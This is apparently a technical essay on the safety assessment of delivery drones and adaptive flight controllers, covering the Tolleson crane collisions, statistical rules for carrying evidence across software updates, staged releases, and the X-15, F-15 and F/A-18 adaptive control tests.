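The two MK30s that hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025 were flying commercial routes. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes NTSB records, describes the first collision. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 and saw no obstruction. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the drone struck it at 9:49, before the crew's next scan, which was due around midday.

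Amazon says it tested for this hazard during development by erecting a crane in the drone's flight path, but it doesn't say how many approaches the drone made or whether the drone had to detect a thin boom at cruising speed.

The published flight tracks also do not establish how high the drones were at impact or whether they tried to avoid the crane. The first drone's track ends about 150 feet from the crane. At the MK30's usual speed of 67 miles per hour, it therefore omits the last second and a half before impact, when a late reaction would have appeared. The track puts the drone about 200 feet above the ground, while the crane operator estimated that both impacts were at 150 to 165 feet. The second drone's track drops from about 200 feet to 60, and Flying notes that it is unclear whether this descent began before the collision. A timed record of each drone's obstacle detections and flight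 decisions would settle whether it tried to avoid the crane.

The NTSB's factual account gives no probable cause and reports no recent software or hardware change. Amazon paused its Arizona flights the next day and planned to resume them the day after, according to Shepardson (2025) in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* says Amazon's review found no system fault and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions.

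"No system fault" could mean that both drones worked as designed. The operation as a whole still failed because it relied on a scan nearly three hours old. More inspections shorten the time a new crane can go unnoticed, but they don't show whether the drone can detect one. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two strikes on the same obstacle suggested a systemic problem, and the sequence of events supports that view.

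A cargo drone from another company, Pyka, crashed for a similar reason. According to NTSB Reports (2026), the Pelican Cargo's wing hit a tree as it descended to land. The tree was about 15 feet taller than those around it, and the operator had missed it when planning the flight. The NTSB attributed the crash to the inaccurate obstacle height used in mission planning. It added that a lidar or similar sensor, which the aircraft lacked, could have detected the tree and aborted the landing. The excerpted record includes no earlier test results or corrective action.

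These two cases are a reason to record the map's version and the time of the last survey with every flight of the delivery aircraft. Without these records, an investigator might blame the obstacle detector for missing a wire when the route planner had put the aircraft too close to it.

### Why accident counts are hard to compare

OPB's *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time with Oregon crashes* (2022) identified ten crashes at the Pendleton range since 2018 that were serious enough to report to the federal government. Nearly all involved Amazon's drone. Without the number of hours flown, this count can't be converted into a crash rate, and some crashes are to be expected at a range where companies test for faults.

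Even when a company publishes its hours, the rate depends on what counts as one event. Flying reports that two MK30s also collided at Pendleton in September 2024, during tests with a motor switched off. Suppose that Amazon's 1,300 test hours cover that collision, the December crashes and the February accident, and that there were no others:

| What counts as an event | Events | Hours per event |
|---|---|---|
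| Each aircraft involved | 5 | 260 |
| Each day with an accident | 3 | 433 |
| Each aircraft that crashed outside a deliberate emergency test | 2 | 650 |
| Each separate cause outside such a test | 1 | 1,300 |

Rates calculated from the same record differ by a factor of five. The last two rows are also too favourable, because they exclude accidents in emergency tests but include those tests' flight hours, which Amazon has not published separately. None of these figures is a failure rate in service, because the mix of test flights was very different from the mix of deliveries.

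Official collections have different gaps. FAA (2024), a guide to the agency's drone anomaly reports, covers minor unexpected events in normal operations, which accident counts leave out. The guide also changed its definition of a drone accident after the NTSB amended its own in 2022, so accident totals that span the change may mix two definitions. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) contains 50 reports that staff selected for relevance, so it can reveal hazards but cannot show how common they are.

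Delivery totals are not enough to compare the safety of aircraft either. Flying reports more than two million deliveries by Wing and Zipline combined, while Amazon had given no update since passing 100 in 2023. A delivery may take five minutes or half an hour, and it may cross farmland or a town. A fair comparison requires each aircraft's flight hours in each set of conditions and the same event definitions for both. Otherwise, a company that reports every exceedance would look more dangerous than one that reports only crashes.

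## How much old evidence counts after an update

Flight hours support a failure rate only for the software version that flew them, so a developer who frequently updates the software may never collect enough hours on any one version. Suppose the delivery aircraft completes 3,000 hours without losing control, spread evenly over 20 versions of its obstacle detector. If no evidence carries over between versions, the last version has only 150 hours, and its upper confidence bound is 3/150, or 0.02 failures per hour, instead of 3/3,000, or 0.001. A fleet flying 100 hours a day would need 30 days to support the 0.001 bound for each version, so the developer could release about twelve versions a year.

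The team can treat the earlier hours in three ways:

| Policy | What the last version can claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard old hours | At most 1 failure in 50 hours | Wastes relevant evidence |
| Pool all hours | At most 1 failure in 1,000 hours | Can hide a bad last version |
| Carry part of the evidence over | Depends on the reason given | The reason may be wrong |

Pooling the hours from all versions is the riskiest option. Suppose the first 19 versions lose control once in 10,000 hours and the twentieth once in 100. Together they would still have a 17% chance of flying 3,000 hours without losing control, and the pooled record would then support a rate ten times lower than the current version's true rate. A forecast based on a steadily improving record has the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues point out that an upward trend in reliability doesn't mean every update is an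 improvement. If the latest update made things worse, the forecast would stay wrong until the next failure.

By contrast, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021). They consider this too strict, because small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do.

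One sound reason to carry evidence over is that the update left part of the aircraft unchanged. If only the detector changed, all 3,000 hours still count for the motors and the radio, but only 150 count for collisions with wires. The detector therefore limits what the team can claim for the whole aircraft.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

The size of a change to the code or parameters is a poor measure of its effect on behaviour. Suppose the detector gives every object a score from 0 to 1, and the aircraft avoids anything that scores above 0.50. Branches score 0.90 and thin wires at dusk score 0.52. If retraining lowers every score by 0.03, the aircraft still avoids the branches, which now score 0.87, but no longer avoids the wires, which now score 0.49.

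After retraining a neural network, the team has to compare how the old and new versions behave, because retraining may change all the parameters at once and each parameter can affect the response to many different images. With ordinary code, an engineer can often trace which functions use an edited line.

For some networks, the team can also prove that a particular behaviour has survived the update. Researchers have used neural networks to compress the large table of decisions in the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Katz and colleagues explain that a verification tool can check whether such a network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the other aircraft is below. The team could repeat this proof for each version. A similar proof would be much harder for the obstacle detector, because nobody can easily define "a wire" as a condition on the pixels of an image.

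### How much to fly after a repair

When a failure reveals a fault, the team repairs it and has to decide how much more to test. The FAA may reset the count of hours to zero. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) showed that this isn't always the most cautious choice.

Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It must handle 4,602 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it must handle another 5,635 after the repair, more than the original test required. The requirement rises because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor, and restarting the count from zero would ignore that evidence.

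The rule for flight hours follows the same reasoning. With $r$ as the permitted failure rate and $j$ as the number of failures so far, the total test time $T$ for 95% confidence satisfies

$$e^{-rT}\sum_{i=0}^{j}\frac{(rT)^i}{i!}=0.05$$

For the example claim of less than one failure in 1,000 hours, this gives a required total of 3,000 test hours with no failures, about 4,740 with one and 6,300 with two. The total doesn't depend on when the failures occurred. An aircraft that fails at hour 500 therefore needs about 4,240 more hours without a failure, and one that fails at hour 2,900 needs about 1,840.

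Littlewood and Wright preferred a second rule, which sets a requirement for future flights instead of the failure rate. With $j$ failures so far, the earlier formula for the chance of getting through the next $t$ hours without a failure becomes

$$\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{j+1}$$

After 3,000 failure-free hours, the aircraft has a 95% chance of flying another 158 hours without a failure. After one failure, it must have flown about 6,080 hours in total to have the same chance.

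| Time of the failure | More hours if the count resets | More hours under the rate rule | More hours under the prediction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 500 | 3,000 | 4,240 | 5,580 |
| Hour 2,900 | 3,000 | 1,840 | 3,180 |

Unlike a reset, the prediction rule always requires more clean hours after a failed test than the original test did. Resets, like the repeated gate attempts described earlier, eventually let a bad aircraft pass. An aircraft that averages exactly one failure per 1,000 hours would need about 19,000 flying hours, on average, to complete 3,000 clean hours in a row, even if none of the repairs had any effect.

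Both rules assume that failures are independent and that the failure rate stays the same after the repair. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for removing the fault, because that fault may have caused only a tiny share of the risk. But they make no allowance for a repair that introduces a worse fault, which they admit is not conservative enough. Assuming an unchanged failure rate may be reasonable after fixing a loose connector, but it is much harder to justify after retraining the obstacle detector, which can change its response to every image.

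### Confidence that the new version is no worse

Many updates don't follow a failure, and the team just believes that version 5 of the detector is at least as good as version 4. Other industries already rely on such comparisons. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions American rules that let a medical device onto the market if it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and a French railway law that requires changes to be at least equivalent in safety. Neither principle determines how much the old system's record should count towards confidence in the new one.

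The two-system form of conservative Bayesian inference gives a way to calculate this. As in the single-system form, the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that version 4 has a failure rate of at most $\epsilon$. The assessor also states a confidence $\phi$ that version 5 is no worse than version 4. Zhao and colleagues found the least favourable beliefs consistent with both statements. They consist of three possibilities:

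- Both versions fail at rate $\epsilon$, with probability $\phi+\theta-1$.
- Both fail just more often than the permitted rate $r$, with probability $1-\theta$.
- Version 4 almost never fails, but version 5 fails just more often than $r$, with probability $1-\phi$.

If version 4 has flown $T_A$ hours and version 5 has flown $T_B$, all without failure, the confidence that version 5 meets the claim is at least

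$$\frac{(\phi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(T_A+T_B)}}{(\phi+\theta-1)\,e^{-\epsilon(T_A+T_B)}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-r(T_A+T_B)}+(1-\phi)\,e^{-rT_B}}$$

The formula treats each flight hour as one independent trial and applies when $\phi+\theta$ is greater than 1. The last term doesn't contain $T_A$, because clean hours with version 4 are not evidence against the possibility that version 4 was excellent and the update spoiled it.

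For the delivery aircraft, take the earlier belief of 80% that version 4 fails at most once in 10,000 hours, and 3,000 clean hours with that version. Confidence in version 4 is then 98%. Version 5 inherits this much:

| Confidence that version 5 is no worse | Confidence in the claim before version 5 flies | Clean hours with version 5 to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 0 |
| 99% | 97% | 0 |
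| 95% | 90% | 800 |
| 90% | 83% | 1,550 |
| 80% | 68% | 2,440 |

If the assessor ignored version 4 and was 80% confident that version 5 fails at most once in 10,000 hours, version 5 would need about 1,700 hours of flying. If the assessor is 90% confident that version 5 is no worse than version 4, the 3,000 old hours reduce that requirement by only about 150 hours. At 80% confidence, version 5 would need more flying than if version 4 were ignored, because "probably no worse than version 4" is a weaker belief than "probably fails at most once in 10,000 hours".

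Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. After 69 million miles without a death, a new version needs no further miles if it is certain to be no worse than the old one. It needs 19 million more if confidence in that is 99%, and 170 million more if confidence is 80%.

The result depends heavily on $\phi$, and a high value is hard to justify. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. But even if none of the team's last 20 updates reduced reliability, the team can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 14% of such updates do. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 updates without a reduction. The team also has to know that none of them reduced reliability, and when failures are rare, it usually can't tell.

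### When more old evidence lowers confidence

Strangely, the formula can give less confidence in a new version when the old one has flown more clean hours. When $\phi$ is 90%, confidence in version 5 before its first flight is 83% if version 4 has flown 3,000 clean hours, but 72% if it has flown 10,000. This is because, under the least favourable beliefs, a longer clean record makes it more probable that version 4 was nearly perfect and version 5 isn't.

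*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect by requiring the assessor to be confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate was. More clean hours with version 4 then keep raising confidence in version 5, up to a ceiling. For the delivery aircraft, with 90% confidence in the update and 80% confidence that each version fails at most once in 10,000 hours, the ceiling is 90% before version 5 flies. Version 5 would then need about 830 clean hours to reach 95%. The proof covers only the limit of a very long record with version 4, so 3,000 hours would give less benefit.

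Some changes can justify the stronger belief. If the team leaves the detector alone and adds an independent rangefinder that can detect wires and stop the aircraft, the new aircraft should hit a wire only in situations where the old one would have hit it too. Some doubt remains, because the rangefinder could cause accidents by stopping the aircraft needlessly. After retraining, however, version 5 may miss wires that version 4 detected, even if it misses fewer overall, so a good record with version 4 is weaker evidence about version 5.

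Salako and colleagues warn that choosing whichever form of belief gives the best result would be "an unethical and dangerous practice". The team should therefore write down its belief and its reasons before running the calculation.

It should also avoid using its beliefs about version 4 as the starting beliefs for version 5. Littlewood and colleagues showed that this shortcut is optimistic even when the new version is certainly better. Suppose there is an 80% chance that version 4 fails once in 10,000 hours and a 20% chance that it fails once in 100. If the higher rate is the true one, the update reduces it to one failure in 1,000 hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours with version 5, the shortcut gives an expected rate of about 1 in 10,000. The correct figure is 1 in 5,500, because 1,000 failure-free hours almost rule out a rate of 1 in 100 but leave 1 in 1,000 quite plausible.

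### The same vehicle in a new season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the two-system method to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Only the car's environment changes, so the example doesn't show how much evidence still counts after a software update. The paper leaves changes to the system for future work.

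The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios from before the update raises it only to about 89.9%. By this calculation, the 1,000 old winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones.

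They omit the proof, and these figures need confirmation. The formulas that Salako and colleagues published for the same kind of beliefs give a smaller rise, from about 0.83 to 0.85, although the old scenarios would replace about 160 new ones. By either calculation, an old scenario is worth less than a fifth of a new one. A delivery service's winter flying would therefore reduce its summer trial only modestly.

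### Releasing an update in stages

Since old flight hours may count for little, the team needs other evidence about each update. A practical procedure for version 5 has seven steps:

1. Freeze the version, including its code, parameters, thresholds and build tools. Any later edit creates version 6.
2. Analyse what changed and which functions could behave differently. This determines which test stages to repeat and which old hours still count. The team states its confidence that version 5 is no worse at this point.
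3. Repeat a fixed set of tests, called regression tests, that earlier versions passed. The set should include every past failure that the team can reproduce.
4. Run versions 4 and 5 side by side on recorded flight data and examine where they disagree.
5. Release version 5 to a few aircraft, starting on the routes with the fewest people below.
6. Compare those aircraft with others that fly version 4 on similar routes in the same weeks.
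7. Expand the release or withdraw it, according to limits set before step 5.

The side-by-side run saves time because engineers need to review only the moments when the two versions disagree. If 500 hours of recordings contain 600 moments when only one version reports an obstacle, an engineer can look at all 600 and count the wires that version 5 newly detects and those it now misses. The comparison can't reveal a wire that both versions miss, and as with any replay, the recorded images don't respond to version 5's commands.

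Gains and losses need separate counts because a better average can hide new failures. In the largest set of simulated encounters described earlier, ACAS Xa had about 73 fewer near collisions per million encounters than the older TCAS. The difference would be the same whether ACAS Xa prevented 73 near collisions and caused none, or prevented 200 and caused 127 new ones.

Lee and colleagues developed a way to search for the new failures, called differential adaptive stress testing. Two simulators run in parallel, one with the new system and one with the old. Both start with the same random disturbances, which may differ once the aircraft begin to behave differently. The search program tries to maximise

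$$\text{score}=f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}}+\sum_t\left(\log p_{\text{new},t}+\log p_{\text{old},t}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the near-collision term from the ordinary adaptive stress testing score, and the logarithms have the same role as before. The score is therefore highest when the new system fails in a plausible encounter that the old system handles well. Searching for failures of the new system and replaying them on the old one is less efficient, because the search may spend much of its time on encounters in which both systems fail.

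### What a small release can reveal

A small release gives little direct evidence about rare failures. If version 5 flies 10 of the fleet's 100 hours a day, it completes 300 hours in a month. Even if it loses control once in 1,000 hours, ten times as often as the team believes version 4 does, the team has only a 26% chance of seeing a failure in that month.

Exceedances are more useful at this stage. Suppose version 4 produces five per 100 hours, so the team expects 15 in 300 hours. It decides in advance to withdraw version 5 if there are 23 or more. The chance of withdrawing version 5 is then about 3% if the rate hasn't changed and 92% if it has doubled. This works only for faults that also cause exceedances, and a detector that fails to detect a wire may cause none before the collision.

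Differences in flying conditions can also distort the comparison. If the team compares version 5's record from June with version 4's from January, better weather could hide a decline in the detector's performance. Assigning versions to aircraft at random and rotating the aircraft among the same routes reduce this problem.

The main benefit of a small release is that it gives operators more time to respond to a fault. If the whole fleet stops after the first loss of control, an isolated fault may cause one accident whether ten aircraft have the update or a hundred. But a shared trigger, such as dust on a sensor, could bring down many updated aircraft before anyone reacts. With ten updated aircraft, a daily review of exceedances also takes place after only 10 hours of flying with version 5, compared with 100 hours for a hundred aircraft.

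Withdrawing version 5 should be quick, so each aircraft needs a stored copy of version 4 that the ground crew has tested with the current map and ground software. If either has changed since version 4 last flew, going back to version 4 creates another untested combination. The hours from the failed release stay in the record under version 5.

### When regression tests stop being informative

Zhao and colleagues list libraries of regression tests among the evidence that could show an update is no worse than the version it replaces. Littlewood and Wright also rely on regression testing to catch failed repairs. Such tests are good at showing whether a known fault has returned, but they are misleading when the team uses them to estimate how the detector will handle wires it hasn't seen.

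Suppose the fixed set contains 500 images of wires. Engineers train 100 candidate detectors, each of which would miss 2% of wires in service, and release the one with the best result. On average, a candidate misses ten of the 500. If the results vary independently, there is about a 63% chance that the best candidate misses three or fewer, a measured miss rate of at most 0.6%, although it is no better in service than the other 99. Choosing the best result fits the release to the test images, even though the engineers trained none of the detectors on them.

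The effect can grow with every version. When engineers see that the detector missed the wire in test 212, they may add similar wires to the training data or adjust a threshold until the detector passes. After 20 versions, a perfect score may not show whether the detector handles wires well in general or only these 500.

The team should keep the old tests to check for known faults, but decide on releases using an independently held set of images from recent flights, like the one recommended for the build-up. Whoever holds the set should report only whether the version passed. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little about the set each time, because engineers can keep submitting candidates until one passes. The team should therefore record how many candidates have been tested on each set and replace the set after a number of uses fixed in advance. It can then add the retired images to the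 regression tests or the training data.

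## Testing an aircraft that learns while it flies

The release procedure for the obstacle detector begins by freezing a version, which doesn't work for the wind compensation. The team has to test the wind compensation's update rule and the range of learned states the rule can produce. It needs to know how far good, poor or false data can move the parameters, and how well the aircraft flies with the parameters that could result.

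Suppose every aircraft in a fleet started from the same parameters $t$ flight hours ago. They now hold different learned states, because they have flown through different weather. If $\pi_t(\theta\mid c)$ is the share of aircraft in state $\theta$ among those now flying in condition $c$, the fleet's failure rate $t$ hours after the reset is

$$\lambda(t)=\sum_c w_c\sum_\theta \pi_t(\theta\mid c)\,\lambda_c(\theta)$$

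The share of aircraft adapted to each kind of weather depends on the current conditions, because weather comes in spells. On the first gusty afternoon after a calm week, most of the fleet is still adapted to calm air. A team that tested gusts only in the middle of a gusty week would not see how aircraft adapted to calm air handle gusts.

### The 200th hour since a reset

If 100 aircraft with fixed software each fly 50 hours without a failure, the team has 5,000 hours of evidence and can rule out a failure rate above about one per 1,700 hours. If the aircraft learn and all began from a reset, all 5,000 hours come from the first 50 hours after a reset, so the trial doesn't test how the aircraft behave in their 200th hour.

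For example, suppose the aircraft loses control an average of once every 10,000 hours during its first 150 hours of learning, and once every 100 hours after that. The 100 aircraft would have a 61% chance of finishing the trial without any of them losing control. In service, about four in ten would lose control between hour 150 and hour 200.

A changing failure rate takes more testing to measure than a constant one. Butler and Finelli explained that, for each point in time, testers would have to put the system into a random state it could be in at that time and then give it random inputs. They added that if measuring a very low constant failure rate is impractical, nobody should expect to measure a changing one.

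A partial version of this is feasible for the delivery aircraft because its target is modest. The table shows how failure-free trials of different designs would cover hours 150 to 200.

| Trial | Hours in total | Hours between 150 and 200 since reset | Failure rate ruled out for that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aircraft, 50 hours each | 5,000 | 0 | None |
| 25 aircraft, 200 hours each | 5,000 | 1,250 | Above 1 in 420 hours |
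| 100 aircraft, 200 hours each | 20,000 | 5,000 | Above 1 in 1,700 hours |

Even these figures are generous, because they treat flight hours as independent. An aircraft that has learned something harmful by hour 150 may retain it for the next 50 hours. Twenty-five aircraft provide only 25 learning histories. If none of them goes wrong, the true proportion of histories that do could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

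A test team could copy the parameters from one aircraft at hour 150 into ten others and fly each for 50 hours. That would give 500 hours of evidence about what happens from that state onwards, but the ten aircraft would still represent only one learning history up to hour 150.

The company could also reset every aircraft after 50 hours. No aircraft would then learn for longer than the first trial covered, but each reset would erase what the aircraft had learned.

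### Aircraft that share what they learn

Suppose the company combines the fleet's data every night, loads the same new parameters into all 100 aircraft, and keeps those parameters fixed during the day. At 100 flight hours a day, the fleet completes 3,000 hours in 30 days but tests only 30 learned states. If one nightly update in 50 is dangerous, the trial has a 55% chance of including none.

Survey statisticians have a correction for observations that come in similar groups. If $n$ hours come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a group resemble each other, the trial is worth roughly

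$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent hours. Here $n$ is 3,000 and $m$ is 100. With no resemblance, all 3,000 hours count. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the trial is worth about 275 hours, and if every aircraft succeeds or fails with the others, it is worth 30.

Aircraft that learn separately over the same town also become somewhat alike, because they fly in the same weather. Flying from several depots would help more than adding aircraft at one. If the company does share updates, it should leave some aircraft on the previous parameters for comparison.

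### How one adaptive control law works

*Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes a controller that NASA flew on a modified F/A-18 fighter. The controller compares the aircraft's response with a mathematical model of how a good aircraft should respond, and adjusts its parameters until the two match. In its simplest form, it has essentially one adaptive parameter for roll and one for pitch.

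Take roll. Let $x$ be the aircraft's actual roll rate and $r$ the pilot's command. The desired roll rate $x_m$ changes over time according to

$$\dot x_m=-a\,x_m+b\,r$$

where the dot means rate of change, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. Damage changes the real aircraft's response by an unknown amount $\theta$:

$$\dot x=-a\,x+b\,(u-\theta x)$$

The controller sends $u=r+\hat\theta x$ to the control surfaces, where $\hat\theta$ is its current estimate of $\theta$. If the estimate is right, the two terms cancel and the damaged aircraft responds like the model. The update rule uses the tracking error $e=x_m-x$:

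$$\dot{\hat\theta}=\Gamma P b\,e\,x$$

$\Gamma$ is the learning rate and $P$ is a positive constant. If the aircraft is rolling right but more slowly than the model, $e$ and $x$ are both positive, so the rule raises $\hat\theta$ and the controller commands a stronger roll.

The standard stability proof combines the tracking error and the parameter error in one quantity:

$$V=Pe^2+\frac{(\hat\theta-\theta)^2}{\Gamma}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \dot V=-2aPe^2\le 0$$

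Since $V$ cannot increase, neither error can grow without limit. A further step in the proof shows that the tracking error shrinks to zero, although the parameter error may not.

The proof requires the damage to act exactly in the form $\theta x$, and the control surfaces to be as effective as the model assumes. Hanson and colleagues also assume that $\theta$ is constant or changes slowly compared with the aircraft's motion. The equations leave out delays and limits on the controls. Other proofs have similar conditions. For example, the proof in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, holds when the commands vary "sufficiently slowly". The commands for a rapid descent to avoid a helicopter may vary too quickly.

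### Delay, saturated controls and uninformative data

Delay makes the update rule correct an error that has already changed. The simple rule in the earlier replay example moved a parameter a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new measurement. If the error it uses is $d$ updates old, the parameter settles only if

$$\eta<2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

The limit is 2 with no delay, but falls to 0.15 with a delay of ten updates, or a fifth of a second at 50 updates a second. The example's $\eta$ of 0.001 is well below that, but most of a correction to the parameter then takes about 20 seconds, and the aircraft can fall from its cruising height in less than four seconds. Adapting to a broken propeller within a second would need an $\eta$ of about 0.02, which leaves much less margin. The aircraft's own slow response reduces the margin further.

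Saturation means that the controls have reached their limit. If a heavy parcel and a strong gust already require full thrust, the aircraft lags behind the model whatever the controller commands. The error persists, so the update rule keeps raising the parameter, which doesn't reduce the error. When the gust ends, the controller reacts far too strongly. Hanson and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulator when the pilot gave rapid commands or the damage didn't fit the assumed form. The simplest rule over-adapted until the control surfaces could not move fast enough and the aircraft became unstable.

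They changed the rule to prevent this. In simplified form, the new one is

$$\dot{\hat\theta}=\frac{\Gamma}{1+Nx^2}\left(Pb\,e\,x-\kappa x^2\hat\theta\right)$$

$N$ slows the learning during violent motion, and $\kappa$ pulls the estimate back towards zero. If the error and the roll rate stay constant, the estimate settles at $Pbe/(\kappa x)$ instead of growing. The estimate loses some accuracy, because $\kappa$ keeps pulling it towards zero even when it is right.

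Uninformative data can leave the wrong parameters in place while the aircraft flies perfectly. Suppose the wind compensation predicts the wind's force as $\theta_1$ times the wind speed plus $\theta_2$, and the true force is 2 newtons for each metre per second. After a week of steady wind at 5 metres per second, all of these learned states predict the correct force of 10 newtons:

| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Predicted force at 5 m/s | Predicted force at 10 m/s |
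|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 N | 20 N |
| 1 | 5 | 10 N | 15 N |
| 0 | 10 | 10 N | 10 N |

In a steady wind, the update rule receives no error to correct, and the flight log looks excellent. When the wind doubles, the last learned state predicts only half the force. A tester has to vary the wind or the aircraft's speed before trusting a small prediction error.

Gibson and Annaswamy designed an adaptive controller for a simulated hypersonic vehicle without considering how the vehicle bends, then evaluated it with bending and time delays included. This is a sensible practice, and the delivery team can follow it by listing every assumption in the proof and deliberately breaking each one.

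### The X-15 and the accident of 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Above the atmosphere, its control surfaces had no air to push against, and during re-entry they became effective again within seconds. A controller with a fixed gain (how strongly it responds to an error) would be too weak at one end of this range of conditions or too strong at the other.

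NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller on one of the three X-15s that set its own gain. The controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the tremble small. It needed no measurements of speed or air density, and its learned state was little more than one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw.

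The controller flew 65 times from December 1961 and reached an altitude of 108 kilometres. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s. It was better in thin air, where it damped oscillations earlier in re-entry, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

However, it often failed to hold the intended gain. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could lower the gain when the aircraft needed it. During re-entry, looseness in the mechanical linkage hid the tremble and left the gain too high. Engineers discovered this problem when they connected the hardware to a full-size simulator of the X-15's controls. An earlier trial of the same concept on an F-101 fighter, which had less of this looseness, had not prepared them for it.

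On two flights, the pilot briefly lost control of roll. In the incident that NASA describes, the pitch gain was already far too high when a modest pitch command set the tail surfaces moving at their maximum speed. The same surfaces controlled roll, and they had no capacity left for it. The saturated signal also masked the tremble that the system used to adjust the gain, so the system raised the gain further.

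The same kind of saturation occurred on the controller's last flight, on 15 November 1967, in which the pilot died. NASA (2015) traces the start of the accident to the motor of a scientific probe. The probe had flown on the X-15 without trouble at lower altitudes, but in thinner air its motor produced electrical arcs that disturbed the flight electronics. One of the pilot's main instruments, modified for another experiment, didn't show which mode it was in, and ground staff didn't tell the pilot about the faults they could see. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also point to oversights in the design of the pilot-aircraft interface.

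On Flight 3-65, the X-15 went into a spin at high altitude and came out of it. The adaptive controller then began an oscillation that prevented recovery in pitch, and the forces on the aircraft broke it apart. Although adaptation didn't start the accident, it removed a chance to survive it. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) called the accident the first and only fatal one in aerospace involving an adaptive flight control system.

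The 64 flights before the accident had no losses, but that record could rule out only a loss rate above about one in 22 flights. All 65 flights total about 13 hours of free flight, at about 12 minutes each.

Engineers had known about the oscillation and considered it harmless on its own. NASA found that describing function analysis, a mathematical technique from the early twentieth century, could explain when it would occur. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case. His warning is a good argument for analysing an update rule on paper before testing it, even with an excellent simulator.

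### Neural networks on the F-15 and simpler rules on the F/A-18

In 2006, NASA tested a neural network that adapted in flight on a modified F-15. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the network had 23 adjustable weights, which it could change 80 times a second. It learned only from errors more than 20% larger than those seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, so that it didn't constantly adapt to small errors. Limits on the weights restricted the network's influence, and a separate flight-critical processor ran the safety monitors.

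The test simulated a failure by freezing one of the two moving tail surfaces. Pulling the stick then produced half the normal pitching force and more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first with everything working, then with the failure, and finally with the failure and the adaptation. The adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforced each other.

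Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes another test in which engineers made the aircraft unstable in pitch by changing how its small forward wings responded. The adaptation increased the stability margin in that test.

The F/A-18 programme was meant to achieve similar benefits with far fewer parameters. Hanson and colleagues compared three update rules of increasing complexity with a controller that didn't adapt. They ran the tests at a single speed and an altitude of 25,000 feet. That altitude left room to recover, and at that speed no unexpected movement of the control surfaces could overload the structure. In ten research flights in 2011, the simpler controllers achieved improvements similar to the F-15's, and handling generally improved as complexity increased. The flights also revealed several harmful interactions between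 the pilot and the adaptation, and the engineers identified fixes for them.

In 2013, NASA used the same aircraft to test an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. According to NASA, the F/A-18 imitated the rocket's slow pitching motion on more than 100 trajectories, including extreme cases. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* gives the controller's first objective as "Do no harm", which meant returning to the conventional design when adaptation wasn't needed. In *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky tested a conventional controller with and without adaptation on a small-scale model of an airliner.

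The small test aircraft in NASA's Learn-to-Fly project estimated their own aerodynamics in flight and adjusted their controllers accordingly. They made small, deliberate control movements to produce informative data for these estimates.

These tests concern adaptation over seconds or minutes. They are good evidence that such adaptation can help a damaged aircraft and that it can interact badly with a pilot. They provide little evidence about an aircraft that carries its learned state from flight to flight for months.

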